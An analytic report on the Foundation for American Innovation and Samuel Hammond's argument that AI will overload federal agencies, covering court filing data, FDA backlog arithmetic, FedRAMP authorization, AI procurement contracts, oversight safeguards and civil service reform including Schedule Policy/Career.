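# The Foundation for American Innovation on AI in government and federal state capacity

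## FAI and Hammond's argument that AI will overload government

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) is a non-profit technology think tank in Washington that tries to bring technologists and policymakers closer together. Part of its work concerns how federal agencies buy technology, hire people and make decisions. It started in Silicon Valley in 2014 under the name Lincoln, to host events for the two groups, which often misunderstood each other, and took its present name in 2023 (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). According to its podcast notes, its project on government efficiency and technology modernization began in 2019, well before ChatGPT.

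FAI generally takes no positions as an institution. Its staff publish their own views and proposals, and may disagree with one another in public. Its money comes from foundations on the left and right and from companies, and its list of corporate supporters and event sponsors includes Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Firms like these stand to gain if agencies adopt AI quickly, which is a reason to check the case for adoption but doesn't make that case wrong.

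The argument that AI will overload government comes mostly from Samuel Hammond, FAI's chief economist and director of AI policy. His FAI staff page, *Samuel Hammond* (2026), lists earlier jobs as an economist for the Canadian government and as director of social policy at the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, where he remains a senior fellow.

Hammond's subject is state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out the policies it has adopted. Jennifer Pahlka, a writer on government technology and a fellow at Niskanen, gives nearly the same definition in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024), the ability to achieve policy goals. In *State Capacity and American Power*, Lewis (2026) defines it as the ability to do what citizens ask, and places the Trump administration's cuts in the context of a much longer decline. Hammond worries about something narrower, throughput,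 which is the number of cases, filings, requests or approvals an agency can process in a given time.

### The argument

In December 2023 Hammond testified to a House subcommittee about President Biden's executive order on AI. His written statement, Hammond's *White House Policy on AI* (2023), warns against what he calls the Horseless Carriage Fallacy, the habit of picturing the car as a carriage minus the horse, with the rest of society unchanged. People make the same mistake about AI, he thinks, when they ask only what a system can do and ignore what happens once everyone has one. Put as premises, the argument runs:

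1. AI makes filings, requests and applications cheap to produce.
2. An agency's capacity to process them depends on its staff and its procedures, and both change slowly.
3. Legitimate use alone can therefore push demand past capacity. Nobody has to abuse anything.
4. So slow adoption of AI inside government carries a risk of its own, which officials must weigh against the risks of adoption.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), for example, lets anyone request federal records. Hammond expects AI agents to file these requests and appeal refusals without human help. Agencies would then need their own software to find and review the documents. He thinks this could eventually make government more open and efficient, but in the interim requests could pile up until they amount to a "de facto Denial of Service attack". Such an attack knocks a website offline by sending it more traffic than it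 can handle.

Hammond expects the same in court, where cheap AI lawyers could bring many more cases, and in rulemaking, where agencies invite public comments and AI can write any number of them. Tax authorities could face more work even if the number of taxpayers doesn't rise, because AI accountants could make each return more complex and slower to check.

In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Hammond argues that liberal governments weaken relative to everyone else, even if they can buy the same tools, because AI spreads faster through the private sector and constitutional rights limit what the state may do with it. He said in *The Narrow Path*, an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, that once ordinary people command so much computing power, it "starts to overwhelm the capabilities of the state".

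Hammond accepts that there is also an opposite danger, that AI could make the state too powerful. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) borrow the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's picture of liberty as a narrow corridor between a state too weak to protect people and a state strong enough to crush them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across nearly all cognitive tasks, could push a country out of the corridor on either side. An agency that adopts AI to keep up with its caseload also acquires better means of surveillance. The fourth premise therefore still requires weighing the added capacity against the risk of surveillance, which the argument about throughput doesn't settle.

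### What has happened in the courts

The federal courts offer the best test among Hammond's cases because researchers can count lawsuits. People who sue without a lawyer (pro se litigants) filed about 23,000 new federal suits a year on average between 2005 and 2022, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). They filed 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024, 41,490 in 2025, and another 29,323 by May 2026.

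The counts come from *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy 2026), a study of more than 4.5 million civil cases by two doctoral students. Excluding prisoners, the self-represented share of cases stayed near 11% for two decades, then reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025. The rise shows up in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure suits, where the main task is to set out the facts clearly. It is essentially absent from patent and securities fraud cases, which take sustained expertise. This pattern fits Hammond's first premise, with the refinement that easier drafting brings in new claims where drafting was the obstacle and does little elsewhere.

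Shah and Levy also counted docket entries, which are logged events such as motions, responses and orders that each take some of the court's time. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. These cases were not ending any sooner. The courts cannot easily expand to handle the extra work, because only Congress can add federal judges.

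Court filings have grown far less than the orders-of-magnitude increase in demand that Hammond told Congress to expect. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) compares the average quarter before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Self-represented filings rose 54.7%, from 4,152 to 6,423, while filings by lawyers fell 3.2% and the whole civil docket grew just 2.9%. The total understates the load, because judges must read self-represented complaints charitably and guide people through procedure. The self-represented share also rose much faster after the release, by about three percentage points a year compared with less than a tenth of a point before. Cohen-Sasson's data end with fiscal 2025, so they don't capture any effect AI agents have had on the docket since.

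It is harder to tell how much of the rise is due to AI. Shah and Levy ran a detector on 1,600 complaints and found AI-written text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026, but they do not claim a causal effect. *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, a critique from Georgetown Law, points out that filings began to climb in 2021, that household debt and missed payments rose over the same years, and that federal agencies that used to sue on people's behalf pulled back in 2025. It also notes that the detector's benchmark did not include legal text.

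Some of this is right. In Cohen-Sasson's data, the self-represented share had already reached 13.06% in the last four quarters before ChatGPT, compared with 11.33% for the whole earlier period. Recessions matter too. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* cites a rise of nearly 13% in such filings from 2007 to 2013, before chatbots could draft them, and Georgetown Law derives a much larger increase, 42% between 2008 and 2012, from Shah and Levy's own figures.

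A rough calculation also supports this. The extra filings since 2022 make up about 35% of all self-represented filings in the later period. Cohen-Sasson's own text measure flags a net 13.9% of freely drafted complaints as AI-drafted, in the two categories where the surge is strongest. The two percentages have different bases, and any detector will miss people who used AI for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves. Still, detectable AI drafting accounts for only part of the growth. Most likely, hardship and weaker enforcement gave more people grievances and AI made it easier to turn a grievance into a lawsuit, though no one has yet measured how much each contributed.

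Courts dismissed 61.1% of the AI-flagged complaints, compared with 53.6% of the unflagged ones, even though the flagged complaints cite more law. Courts therefore receive more documents that look competent but that someone must still read closely to dismiss them.

Hammond gave no volumes for information requests, public comments or tax in his testimony, so his claims about them remain forecasts. The court data lend those forecasts some support, since making a records request or a public comment also mostly involves writing.

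### Fifty drugs a year

Hammond's drug example concerns a surge in good applications. A week before the hearing, Google DeepMind had announced an AI model that found 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable, which Hammond described as nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves around 50 new drugs in a typical year. If the same happened in medicine, Hammond said, the FDA clearly could not approve 500, 5,000 or 50,000 new molecules a year under business as usual.

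The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't describe real FDA workloads. If 500 drugs a year arrive ready for approval and the agency clears 50, the backlog grows by 450 a year and reaches 2,250 after five years. At 50 a year, a drug that joins the end of that queue waits 45 years.

Now suppose the reviewers get AI, and that 60% of the work behind each approval is reading, checking and drafting, which AI can speed up. The other 40% is steps that the rules require and software can't shorten, such as inspections, meetings and formal sign-offs.

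| Illustrative case | Approvals a year | Backlog after five years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 2,250 |
| Reading and drafting ten times faster | about 109 | about 1,955 |
| Reading and drafting instantaneous | 125 | 1,875 |
| Ten times faster, and new rules cut the required steps to a tenth | 500 | 0 |

Even if the AI read instantly, the agency could process only 125 applications, because the required steps would still take 40% of the old effort. To keep pace with 500, it would have to shrink those steps as well or employ at least four times as many people, even with the AI. Better tools therefore fix only part of a backlog, and fixing the rest requires changing the rules. How much the tools help depends on the required steps' share of the effort, which differs from agency to agency. If those steps took only 5% of the effort, tenfold faster reading alone would raise capacity to about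 345.

The example has weak spots. The FDA's fifty approvals a year partly reflect how many good drugs companies submit, so the figure doesn't measure how many applications reviewers can handle. A company must also test a candidate molecule in people before applying for approval, and AI that proposes molecules doesn't by itself recruit patients or speed up trials. The crystals are likewise a model's predictions, and someone still has to make each material and find a use for it. If AI did multiply drug candidates, the first backlog would probably form at clinical trials and reach the FDA's reviewers later. Hammond would still have a point about rules, since regulators decide which trials a drug needs, but that is different from saying that applications would overwhelm the agency.

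### Firmware-level reform

Hammond calls changing the required steps "firmware-level" reform, after the low-level code built into a device beneath the programs a user installs. In *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2024), a list of short claims from his newsletter, he says this means reforming the civil service, procurement, administrative procedure and the structure of agencies. He adds that Congress would need to legislate at a pace unseen since Franklin Roosevelt's presidency.

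Hammond also sees a use for ordinary AI tools. His testimony describes how the roughly 30 Federal Trade Commission lawyers who police competition in health care read tens of thousands of subpoenaed emails by hand. A language model could pick out the worst emails for a lawyer to verify, and private firms on the other side surely do this already. He also asked for government-wide authorization of common AI services and a survey of which federal jobs AI could affect. He said the aim was to make staff more productive, not to shrink the bureaucracy for its own sake.

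The best evidence that tools alone are not enough is a small case in the paper by Bullock and colleagues. A tax department tested a model for spotting fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged did not exist, but the follow-up stalled because the department had no clear process for tracking the flags and acting on them.

That case, in which the tax department failed because it lacked a process, fits poorly with the most disputed of the theses. This thesis holds that extra layers of process and oversight on public-sector AI, such as those in a directive from Biden's Office of Management and Budget, tangibly raise "the risk of systemic government failure". Hammond had sounded less certain in December 2023, when he told the subcommittee that new AI boards inside agencies might speed adoption through coordination or might waste their time on phantom risks. A thesis-by-thesis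 reply, *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One*, agrees with him that AI agents could destabilize most American institutions and that delay over minor concerns does harm. It still rejects the claim about oversight, arguing that systemic failure would be inevitable with no such policies at all, though its author admits that this is not a strong area for him. Neither he nor Hammond offers a measurement. The thesis is plausible for a review that delays a document-search tool for a year, but much less so for a check on software that decides who gets benefits, because an error repeated across thousands of cases would itself be a failure of government.

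ChinaTalk's interview *Jen Pahlka* discusses 7,119 pages of New Jersey rules on unemployment insurance. Pahlka thinks AI could help governments cut through such accumulated rules but can't replace the political will to do it, since nearly every dysfunctional policy benefits somebody. (Her Recoding America Fund is among FAI's donors.) *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes the Trump administration as working at cross-purposes with itself on administrative capacity, with deep cuts to the workforce and whole agencies eliminated. Hammond assumes in his second premise that staffing changes slowly, but in 2025 the administration chose to cut it quickly.

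### Estonia, and whether agencies can limit demand

In a February 2026 interview on *ForeCast* (2026), the podcast of the research group Forethought, Hammond asked whether liberal democracy could survive AGI at all. He still spoke of denial-of-service attacks on courts and regulators, and he had two new worries: that falling transaction costs (the cost of finding, bargaining with and monitoring other people) could draw people away from government services towards private ones, and that perfect enforcement of existing laws would be effectively totalitarian. He offered Estonia as a model, along with what he called government-as-API. An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed format for one program to request something from another and get an answer.

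Estonia has much of the necessary infrastructure. Microsoft's *Public Sector Future podcast* (2021) identifies two foundations, a digital identity and X-Road, a platform through which organisations exchange and reuse data. At Chatham House, the country's president, Alar Karis, said that Estonians can now divorce online, though they must still marry in person, and that most vote electronically. A system like this can handle routine requests without involving an official, so the number it can process depends on computers rather than staff. That would help a great deal with licences, records and benefit claims that depend on facts the state already holds, but less with a contested lawsuit or the review of a new drug, where somebody has to exercise judgment.

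The other way to handle too many submissions is to limit them. Shah and Levy open with *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that received five times its usual submissions in early 2023 and temporarily stopped accepting them. Federal courts can't do that. They charge $405 to file a suit, about double the median fee in state courts, but filings surged anyway. A fee high enough to prevent the surge would also keep out people with good claims.

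Identity checks would catch one person posing as a thousand commenters, but they would not help in the situation Hammond describes, where a thousand real people each have something to say. Limits on how often one person may file have a similar gap. Cohen-Sasson finds that AI-flagged complaints come disproportionately from first-time filers, whom such limits would not affect.

Volume limits look more promising against companies. Georgetown Law points to evidence from state courts that corporate filers use AI too, especially in debt collection, where a handful of firms bring most of the predatory cases and count on winning by default. A fee that rose with the number of suits would charge those firms more without raising the fee for first-time plaintiffs. Courts could not impose such a fee on their own. Legislators would have to change the rules on filing fees, which would be a small part of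 the reform Hammond is asking for.

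## Proposals for buying and using AI in federal agencies

FAI's most detailed proposals for buying and using AI in federal agencies concern security authorization and contracts, but other steps are involved too. Suppose the Federal Trade Commission lawyers in Hammond's example want software to search subpoenaed emails. Their agency must first agree that they need it and find the money. Security officials must then approve the product, and a contracting officer must buy it on acceptable terms. Finally, the lawyers must start using it, and someone must check that it works. FAI finds fault with all of these steps.

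### Need and funding

FAI wants agencies to have to justify withholding an AI tool from staff, who have usually had to justify getting one. *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025), FAI's post on the strategy the White House released that July, highlights an instruction that agencies, wherever practicable, give employees access to advanced language models, and training in them, if their work could benefit. FAI thinks this shifts the burden of proof to each agency's Chief AI Officer, the official responsible for promoting AI there. The instruction would probably get FTC lawyers a general chatbot, but it wouldn't settle whether they may load confidential evidence into it.

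The plan came with three executive orders. *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment* (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025) describes the package as emphasizing speed in buying and deploying AI. FAI says several parts match its earlier recommendations to the White House, but this doesn't show that FAI shaped the text. Dean Ball, who helped draft the plan as a White House adviser, became a senior fellow at FAI only after the plan was released.

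According to FAI's *An Efficiency Agenda for Congress* (2026), the government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT. About 80% of that goes to operations and maintenance, including for legacy systems (old systems that agencies still depend on), which leaves roughly $20 billion for everything new. FAI wants Congress to modernize legacy systems. The Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) argues that agencies need newer systems that exchange data to get the full benefit of AI.

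The 80% figure doesn't measure waste, however, because every working system costs money to run, and a subscription to a modern cloud service is an operating cost too. A more useful figure would be how much agencies spend on systems they would replace if they had the cash up front.

Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund in 2017 to provide some of that cash. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the fund's resources at an initial $250 million plus $1 billion from a pandemic relief law. The fund's call for AI proposals led to $51 million of projects, about 0.05% of one year's federal IT spending. Applicants face heavy paperwork and generally have to repay the money out of future savings or budgets. Getting money through the ordinary budget is no easier, because agencies start preparing it a year and a half before the fiscal year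 begins and must guess what AI will be able to do and what it will cost by then.

### Security authorization

A supplier of cloud software can take its product through FedRAMP, a federal programme whose security reviews many agencies can rely on. An official at each agency then grants an "authorization to operate", accepting the remaining risk of running it there. A trade group that represents OpenAI and others told FedScoop that FedRAMP approval is in effect "a license to participate". Companies also complain of unclear timelines and expensive reviews.

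In his 2023 testimony, Hammond proposed handling AI the same way. The government would evaluate the most common AI services once and authorize them for every agency, so that Chief AI Officers could concentrate on systems built for a single agency's needs. FedRAMP already applies security and privacy controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of AI* (Hammond, 2023), a comment filed with OMB the same day as the testimony, proposes adding NIST's framework for managing AI risks to that review.

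Part of this has happened. In August 2025 GSA announced that FedRAMP would prioritize conversational AI services for routine use by federal workers. To qualify, a service needed demand from agencies, a place in GSA's catalogue of pre-approved suppliers (the Multiple Award Schedule), and the ability to meet the requirements of FedRAMP 20x within two months. FedRAMP 20x is a redesigned review that relies on automated checks and is meant to drop the old requirement for a sponsoring agency. GSA said it cut the wait from months to a few weeks, but conceded that the focus on AI would affect the timing of FedRAMP's other projects. GSA credited the idea to the FedRAMP Board and the council of federal chief information officers, and did not mention FAI.

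Those criteria cover demand, availability and security. They don't include Hammond's AI risk review or any check of whether a model is accurate or treats people fairly. His review would be hard to add. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 purchases at four agencies, too few to represent the whole government, and draws on interviews with officials at those agencies and the Commerce Department. NIST officials told GAO's auditors that no well-defined universal tests for AI exist yet because the services vary so much. For example, a model that drafts memos well may judge benefit claims poorly.

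Suppliers also keep replacing their models. A traditional FedRAMP package describes a service as it is at the start, and a major change can trigger a new assessment at each agency. A single authorization therefore works better for the security of the service that hosts a model than for the behaviour of the model itself.

### The contract

Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that awarding a contract under the ordinary acquisition rules can take two years, and that at this pace agencies are no longer buying innovation. In its submission to the White House, FAI asked for procurement reforms that would promote open-source AI and reduce the compliance burdens that favour large incumbents.

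The administration has mostly relied on central purchasing. Through OneGov, which began in April 2025, GSA negotiates prices for the whole government. By August it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its USAi platform gives agencies several companies' models in one place. GSA wants to pay for USAi by usage because it doesn't expect most employees to use the platform much.

Shared contracts save time, but they can leave an agency with weaker terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy a tool that helped communities plan for disasters because a new contract would have missed its deadlines. FEMA then could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award.

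GSA proposed a clause setting standard terms for AI sold through its catalogue. In a public comment on the draft, *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, FAI supported the clause's aim but expected it to reduce the number of suppliers, slow updates and raise prices, partly because companies would have to build separate federal versions of their products. FAI proposed a minimal set of terms that no agency could waive, covering privacy, government data and its separation from other customers' data, and incident reporting. Agencies would add terms to individual orders according to the risk. FAI pointed out that OMB had already narrowed, delayed and finally rescinded a similar government-wide regime for software security.

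A minimal baseline makes sense when the same clause has to cover a memo-drafting assistant and a system that assesses veterans' claims. But each agency would have to write the extra terms, and officials at all five agencies told GAO that they struggled to define requirements and contract terms and had too few technical experts. They wanted ready-made language that other agencies had vetted. FAI's approach would work better with optional clauses for different levels of risk. OMB has told agencies to share such language through a repository that GSA runs, but four of the agencies were not systematically collecting the lessons that would fill it, and all four accepted GAO's recommendation to start.

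FAI's request to narrow the terms on data rights and portability (the ability to move to another supplier) is harder to defend. FEMA couldn't share an AI system's assessments of disaster damage with state and federal partners because it hadn't secured the right to do so when it signed the contract. Agencies may also need to leave a supplier quickly. By April 2026, for example, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, the first US company to be given that designation, according to Brookings. FAI cites earlier GAO findings that restrictive licensing raised cloud costs and limited agencies' choice of provider. Vendors impose those restrictions, so the findings seem to support firmer government terms. Looser terms would benefit the companies selling AI, several of which fund FAI.

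GSA issued the clause around the end of September 2026 and made it mandatory from October 19, while formal rulemaking continued. In *‘Hallelujah’*, Will (2026) quotes a GSA spokesperson saying that the revisions reduce duplicative compliance and make the terms more commercially workable. FAI had asked for such changes, but so had many others over two rounds of comment, and no public account credits FAI with any of them. The closest visible match between a proposal and the revisions is the new definition of protected government data, which closely resembles a test proposed by Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University.

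The revision also removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", a requirement from one of the July 2025 executive orders. FAI had welcomed that order and thought companies could largely comply by disclosing information such as a model's system prompt (its standing instructions). Tillipman calls the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Contractors must still provide related documentation on request, and the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Will's interviewees at civil liberties groups fear officials could interpret that phrase too broadly.

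### Putting the tools to use

Hammond would have a lawyer verify whatever the FTC's AI search tool finds. This catches emails the tool flags by mistake, but not damning ones it misses. If a company hands over 50,000 emails, 100 of them damning, and the tool flags 500, including 90 of the damning ones, the lawyers will read those 500 and never see the other ten damning emails. Even if they also read a random 1,000 of the unflagged emails, they would have only about an 18% chance of finding any of the ten. It would be better to test the tool on an old case whose emails lawyers have already read in full. OMB's purchasing guidance supports this kind of testing, since it tells agencies to keep their test data out of the vendor's reach.

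FAI's *An Efficiency Agenda for the Executive Branch* (2024), published just before that year's presidential election, urged the next president to use AI to streamline operations and reduce bureaucracy, and separately to cut back regulations. The 2026 agenda for Congress combines the two by recommending AI for reviewing old rules, and cites states and municipalities that have already done this. A bill in Congress, H.R. 7226, would have OMB work with NIST to get regulators to use AI to find unnecessary, outdated and redundant rules, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Federal Bill of the Month* (2026), which supports the bill.

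Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* agrees that AI is well suited to this kind of analysis of legal text. It objects that the sponsors of the Ohio, Virginia and federal efforts openly want deregulation, so the software will serve that goal and can't provide neutral analysis. It notes that Ireland relied on people to carry out a nonpartisan revision of its statutes.

The objection is stronger for some rules than for others. Software can find two sections that require the same form, or a reference to an office that closed years ago, and anyone can check the result. But whether a rule is "unnecessary" is a judgment that depends on what the reader thinks the government should do. Even with the AI's list, an agency generally still has to propose each repeal, take public comments and defend the decision in court, so a faster review may simply lengthen the queue for those steps.

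### What holds agencies back

GSA's *AI in action* (2025) calls authorization one of the biggest hurdles to federal AI adoption. Whether it is the biggest depends on how an agency buys AI. In the following table, the two-year figure for a new contract comes from the VA officials, and the other durations are assumptions. The table shows the steps one after the other, though in practice they can overlap.

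| Illustrative route | Contract | Authorization | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contract, slow authorization | 24 months | 9 months | 33 months |
| New contract, fast authorization | 24 months | 1 month | 25 months |
| Existing contract, slow authorization | 2 months | 9 months | 11 months |
| Existing contract, fast authorization | 2 months | 1 month | 3 months |

Faster authorization cuts the wait by almost three-quarters when an agency can order from an existing contract, but by only a quarter when it needs a new one. Hammond's proposal concerned common services, where the larger reduction applies.

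Adoption grew quickly even under the old process. Brookings found that agencies reported 710 AI uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, with the 2025 total 69% higher than in 2024. Reported uses therefore roughly tripled between 2023 and 2024, before FedRAMP 20x launched. Some of the increase reflects clearer reporting rules, and agencies describe their own uses inconsistently. Nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still at the pilot stage or earlier.

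Brookings names procurement, funding, public distrust, a shortage of skilled staff and a culture of avoiding risk as the main obstacles. Technologists who had expanded successful pilots stressed that they needed a supervisor's explicit permission to experiment. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that linking AI to job cuts made staff even warier. The main study lists FedRAMP and the Paperwork Reduction Act among several rules written with static software in mind. Under the Act, an agency can wait six to nine months for permission to survey the public about a tool.

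GAO's list of six problem areas also doesn't include authorization. The six are access to experts, rights over data and intellectual property, slow acquisition, unclear requirements, testing, and cost. GAO was studying purchasing, so officials may have had less reason to bring up security reviews. Even so, the officials' examples describe problems that faster authorization wouldn't fix. VA staff buying a system to help assess benefit claims lacked the expertise to set good criteria for choosing a supplier. For one combat vehicle, the Army turned down AI targeting software that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the whole fleet.

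Hammond was probably right about ready-made assistants, particularly for small agencies. Eleven small agencies reported a total of only 60 uses of AI in 2025, and few have the resources to repeat another agency's security review. For systems central to an agency's mission, the shortage of experts seems to be the bigger obstacle, because agencies need them to set requirements, choose suppliers and test the systems.

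### Oversight and its safeguards

President Biden's 2023 order gave each agency an AI governance board. Hammond's main concern was that a definition of AI written in 2023 could soon put almost everything an agency runs under its board, because AI is increasingly part of ordinary software such as video compression. He also noted that OMB was already two years late with AI guidance that a 2020 law required, and asked it to find out why before adding another layer of process. He wanted OMB to review periodically whether the framework was working.

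President Trump revoked Biden's order but kept many of its structures, including Chief AI Officers and public inventories of AI uses. By July 2025, GAO had counted 94 government-wide AI requirements and ten oversight and advisory groups. The count doesn't measure how much delay these requirements and groups cause. In her essay for the Niskanen Center, Pahlka argues that the debate focuses too much on how tightly to constrain AI and too little on whether agencies are competent to deploy it.

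The case for safeguards rests on the harm that faulty automated decisions have done to individuals. Dutch tax officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and an Australian scheme sent welfare recipients automated demands for money they did not owe. Both failures caused serious financial and psychological harm, Brookings notes, and the Dutch one helped bring down the government.

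American agencies have loosened some of their controls. Under Biden, extra scrutiny applied to AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome, while the current rules cover only AI that is the "principal basis" for one. Among the uses Brookings could match across both years, agencies downgraded 32, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. More than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the required information on risk management. Agencies may still have had protections in place, but these requirements often didn't stop them from going ahead. That weakens the claim that safeguards are what holds agencies back.

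Hammond replies that officials may spend their time on "phantom risks, like bias or discrimination, that aren't unique to AI". Bias and discrimination are still risks even if they aren't unique to AI, so his remark works better as an argument about who should check for them. An agency's existing civil rights and legal staff could review an AI system as they would any other procedure. FAI's contract proposal also keeps stricter terms for riskier uses. The disagreement is therefore partly about where to put the safeguards, and there is little reason to expect agencies that haven't completed the current forms to tailor safeguards carefully.

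Hammond takes surveillance more seriously. He imagines cameras on farms and work sites, with AI monitoring them continuously for safety violations, and warns that legislators wrote many laws expecting loose enforcement. Most drivers roll through stop signs, and a car that reported every violation would make an ordinary traffic rule oppressive. He wants designers to build privacy protections into any system that could also be used for surveillance. FAI called the lack of a strategy on privacy and civil liberties a major omission from the 2025 Action Plan.

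Hammond would also use AI to monitor the agencies themselves. Since most of their work and communications are now machine-readable, managers could use AI to track staff performance and generate reports, and Congress could monitor an agency in near real time. He calls this "Inspector General-GPT", after the independent watchdogs inside agencies. He doesn't say who would control access to the messages, how the system would treat confidential or legally privileged material, or what employees could do about a mistaken summary.

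It would also depend on what officials write down. In January 2023, VA retired an AI system for detecting suicidal intent in veterans' survey responses after deciding that it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. The officials responsible told GAO that they had not documented the lessons, although VA was buying several other AI systems for suicide prevention. An AI searching the department's files for those lessons would have found little.

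## Civil service reform and the automation of officials' work

In his 2023 testimony, Hammond urged Congress to demand a survey from the White House and OMB of which federal jobs AI could affect. He wanted it to show where new laws would help agencies use AI. He called much bureaucratic work "especially low-hanging fruit for AI", and had in mind an estimate by OpenAI researchers that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of 80% of American workers. In that estimate, accountants, auditors and legal secretaries had an exposure rate of 100%.

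Hammond's stated aim was to make staff more productive, not to cut jobs for the sake of it, but a survey can't guarantee that outcome. Suppose 100 claims examiners spend half their time reading files, and AI halves the reading time. Each case then takes three-quarters as long. The office could decide a third more cases with the same staff, or the same number with 75 people. The exposure score would be the same either way, and managers and Congress would still have to choose. Hammond noted that many large companies were already cutting staff, or planning to, because they expected such gains.

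Part of this work may already have been done. FAI's January 2026 agenda for Congress cites a Biden-era White House report on how AI could disrupt certain government positions.

### Experts and procedures

Kevin Hawickhorst, a research fellow at FAI, is more concerned with whether agencies employ people who know their subject. In *Personnel Is Policy*, a 2025 American Affairs essay on the history of federal agencies, he argues that the government once attracted such people because of how it organized their work.

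Around 1900 the Department of Agriculture (USDA) had ten main bureaus, each devoted to a subject such as soils, forests or insects. The Bureau of Entomology studied insects, regulated diseased crops and gave farmers grants to protect their fields. In an interview, ChinaTalk's *Civil Service*, Hawickhorst says a company could pay an entomologist more, but the bureau offered research, enforcement and work with farmers in a single career. In the 1910s two-thirds of USDA's bureau chiefs held graduate degrees, although American universities then awarded only a few hundred PhDs a year.

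Between the 1930s and the 1950s, reformers regrouped agencies by function, putting research in one, regulation in another and grants in a third. Academics had used this method to simplify state governments, where a governor might face more than a hundred semi-independent officials. Business leaders liked that it resembled the structure of a corporation. Farm groups wanted aid separated from regulation so that the agencies giving aid would be friendlier to them. Hawickhorst thinks that the change left technical people with no obvious place to work, that agencies which only gave out grants came to identify with the recipients, and that expertise came to mean knowing the procedures rather than the work itself.

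Gifford Pinchot, who founded the Forest Service, predicted much of this damage in the 1930s, so the argument doesn't rest only on hindsight. But Hawickhorst concedes that reorganization alone is too simple an explanation for the decline in state capacity. Pay is another likely cause. In his example, a company today offers an entomologist ten times the government's salary, and reviving the old bureau wouldn't close that gap. The Forest Service and the Soil Conservation Service kept their subject areas when USDA reorganized. Hawickhorst doesn't compare them with the bureaus that disappeared, which would test his theory better than comparing USDA before and after. A reader with 25 years in government replied to the interview that the experts are still there, and that a larger country, more statutes and more reporting have made their work harder.

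Hawickhorst's recommendations on organization are the most concrete. He wants bureaus that combine research, regulation and grants on one subject, starting with a Bureau of Ships like the one Congress created in 1940. Congress set up that bureau, with engineers in charge, when the Navy couldn't build enough ships. For hiring, he would recruit through professional societies and vocational schools, and have staff work alongside state agencies and universities. He would also consider bringing back uniforms. He praises the Trump administration for making the federal jobs website reject résumés longer than two pages, when 10 to 15 had been normal. He says less about training, but in the bureaus he admires, people learned by moving between the laboratory, regulation and the field.

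None of this depends on AI. Hawickhorst's other essay for American Affairs, *Accounting for State Capacity*, points out that Franklin Roosevelt's administration sent Congress hundreds of pages of spending reports every ten days, using punch cards. A lack of computing power is therefore unlikely to explain any trouble Congress has following spending today.

### Accountability and Schedule F

Hawickhorst considers protections against dismissal less important than whom agencies hire. In its agenda, FAI puts more weight on holding existing staff to account. It notes that the government spends $360 billion a year on more than two million civilian employees, calls their accountability for performance a longstanding challenge, and asks Congress to improve it through civil service reform.

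President Trump has instead sought accountability through Schedule F, a job category he created in 2020 that would make career officials who work on policy easier to dismiss. President Biden revoked it in 2021, and Trump revived it in January 2025. It is now called Schedule Policy/Career. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), it covers career jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character" whose holders aren't normally replaced when a new president takes office.

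The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) completed the Schedule Policy/Career rule in February 2026. Employees moved into this category lose the usual procedures before dismissal and the right to appeal afterwards. Their own agency, instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel, now enforces the ban on retaliating against whistleblowers, though OPM (2026) has issued model policies against retaliation and political discrimination. FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career* quotes OPM's director, Scott Kupor, as saying that agencies can now remove these employees "effectively at-will".

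A live panel with Hammond and Pahlka, which Ruiz released as *How to Build State Capacity* on his podcast, Statecraft, covered whether Trump should use Schedule F, among other topics. Both think the civil service needs reform. Hammond counts it among the basic rules that government must change, and *The How We Need Now* (Pahlka and Greenway 2024) includes the heading "Hire the right people and fire the wrong ones" in its agenda. Hammond expects the demands created by AI to force reform, while Pahlka puts more emphasis on political will. Wanting to dismiss poor performers doesn't commit either of them to Schedule F, because that category selects people by the kind of job they do rather than their performance.

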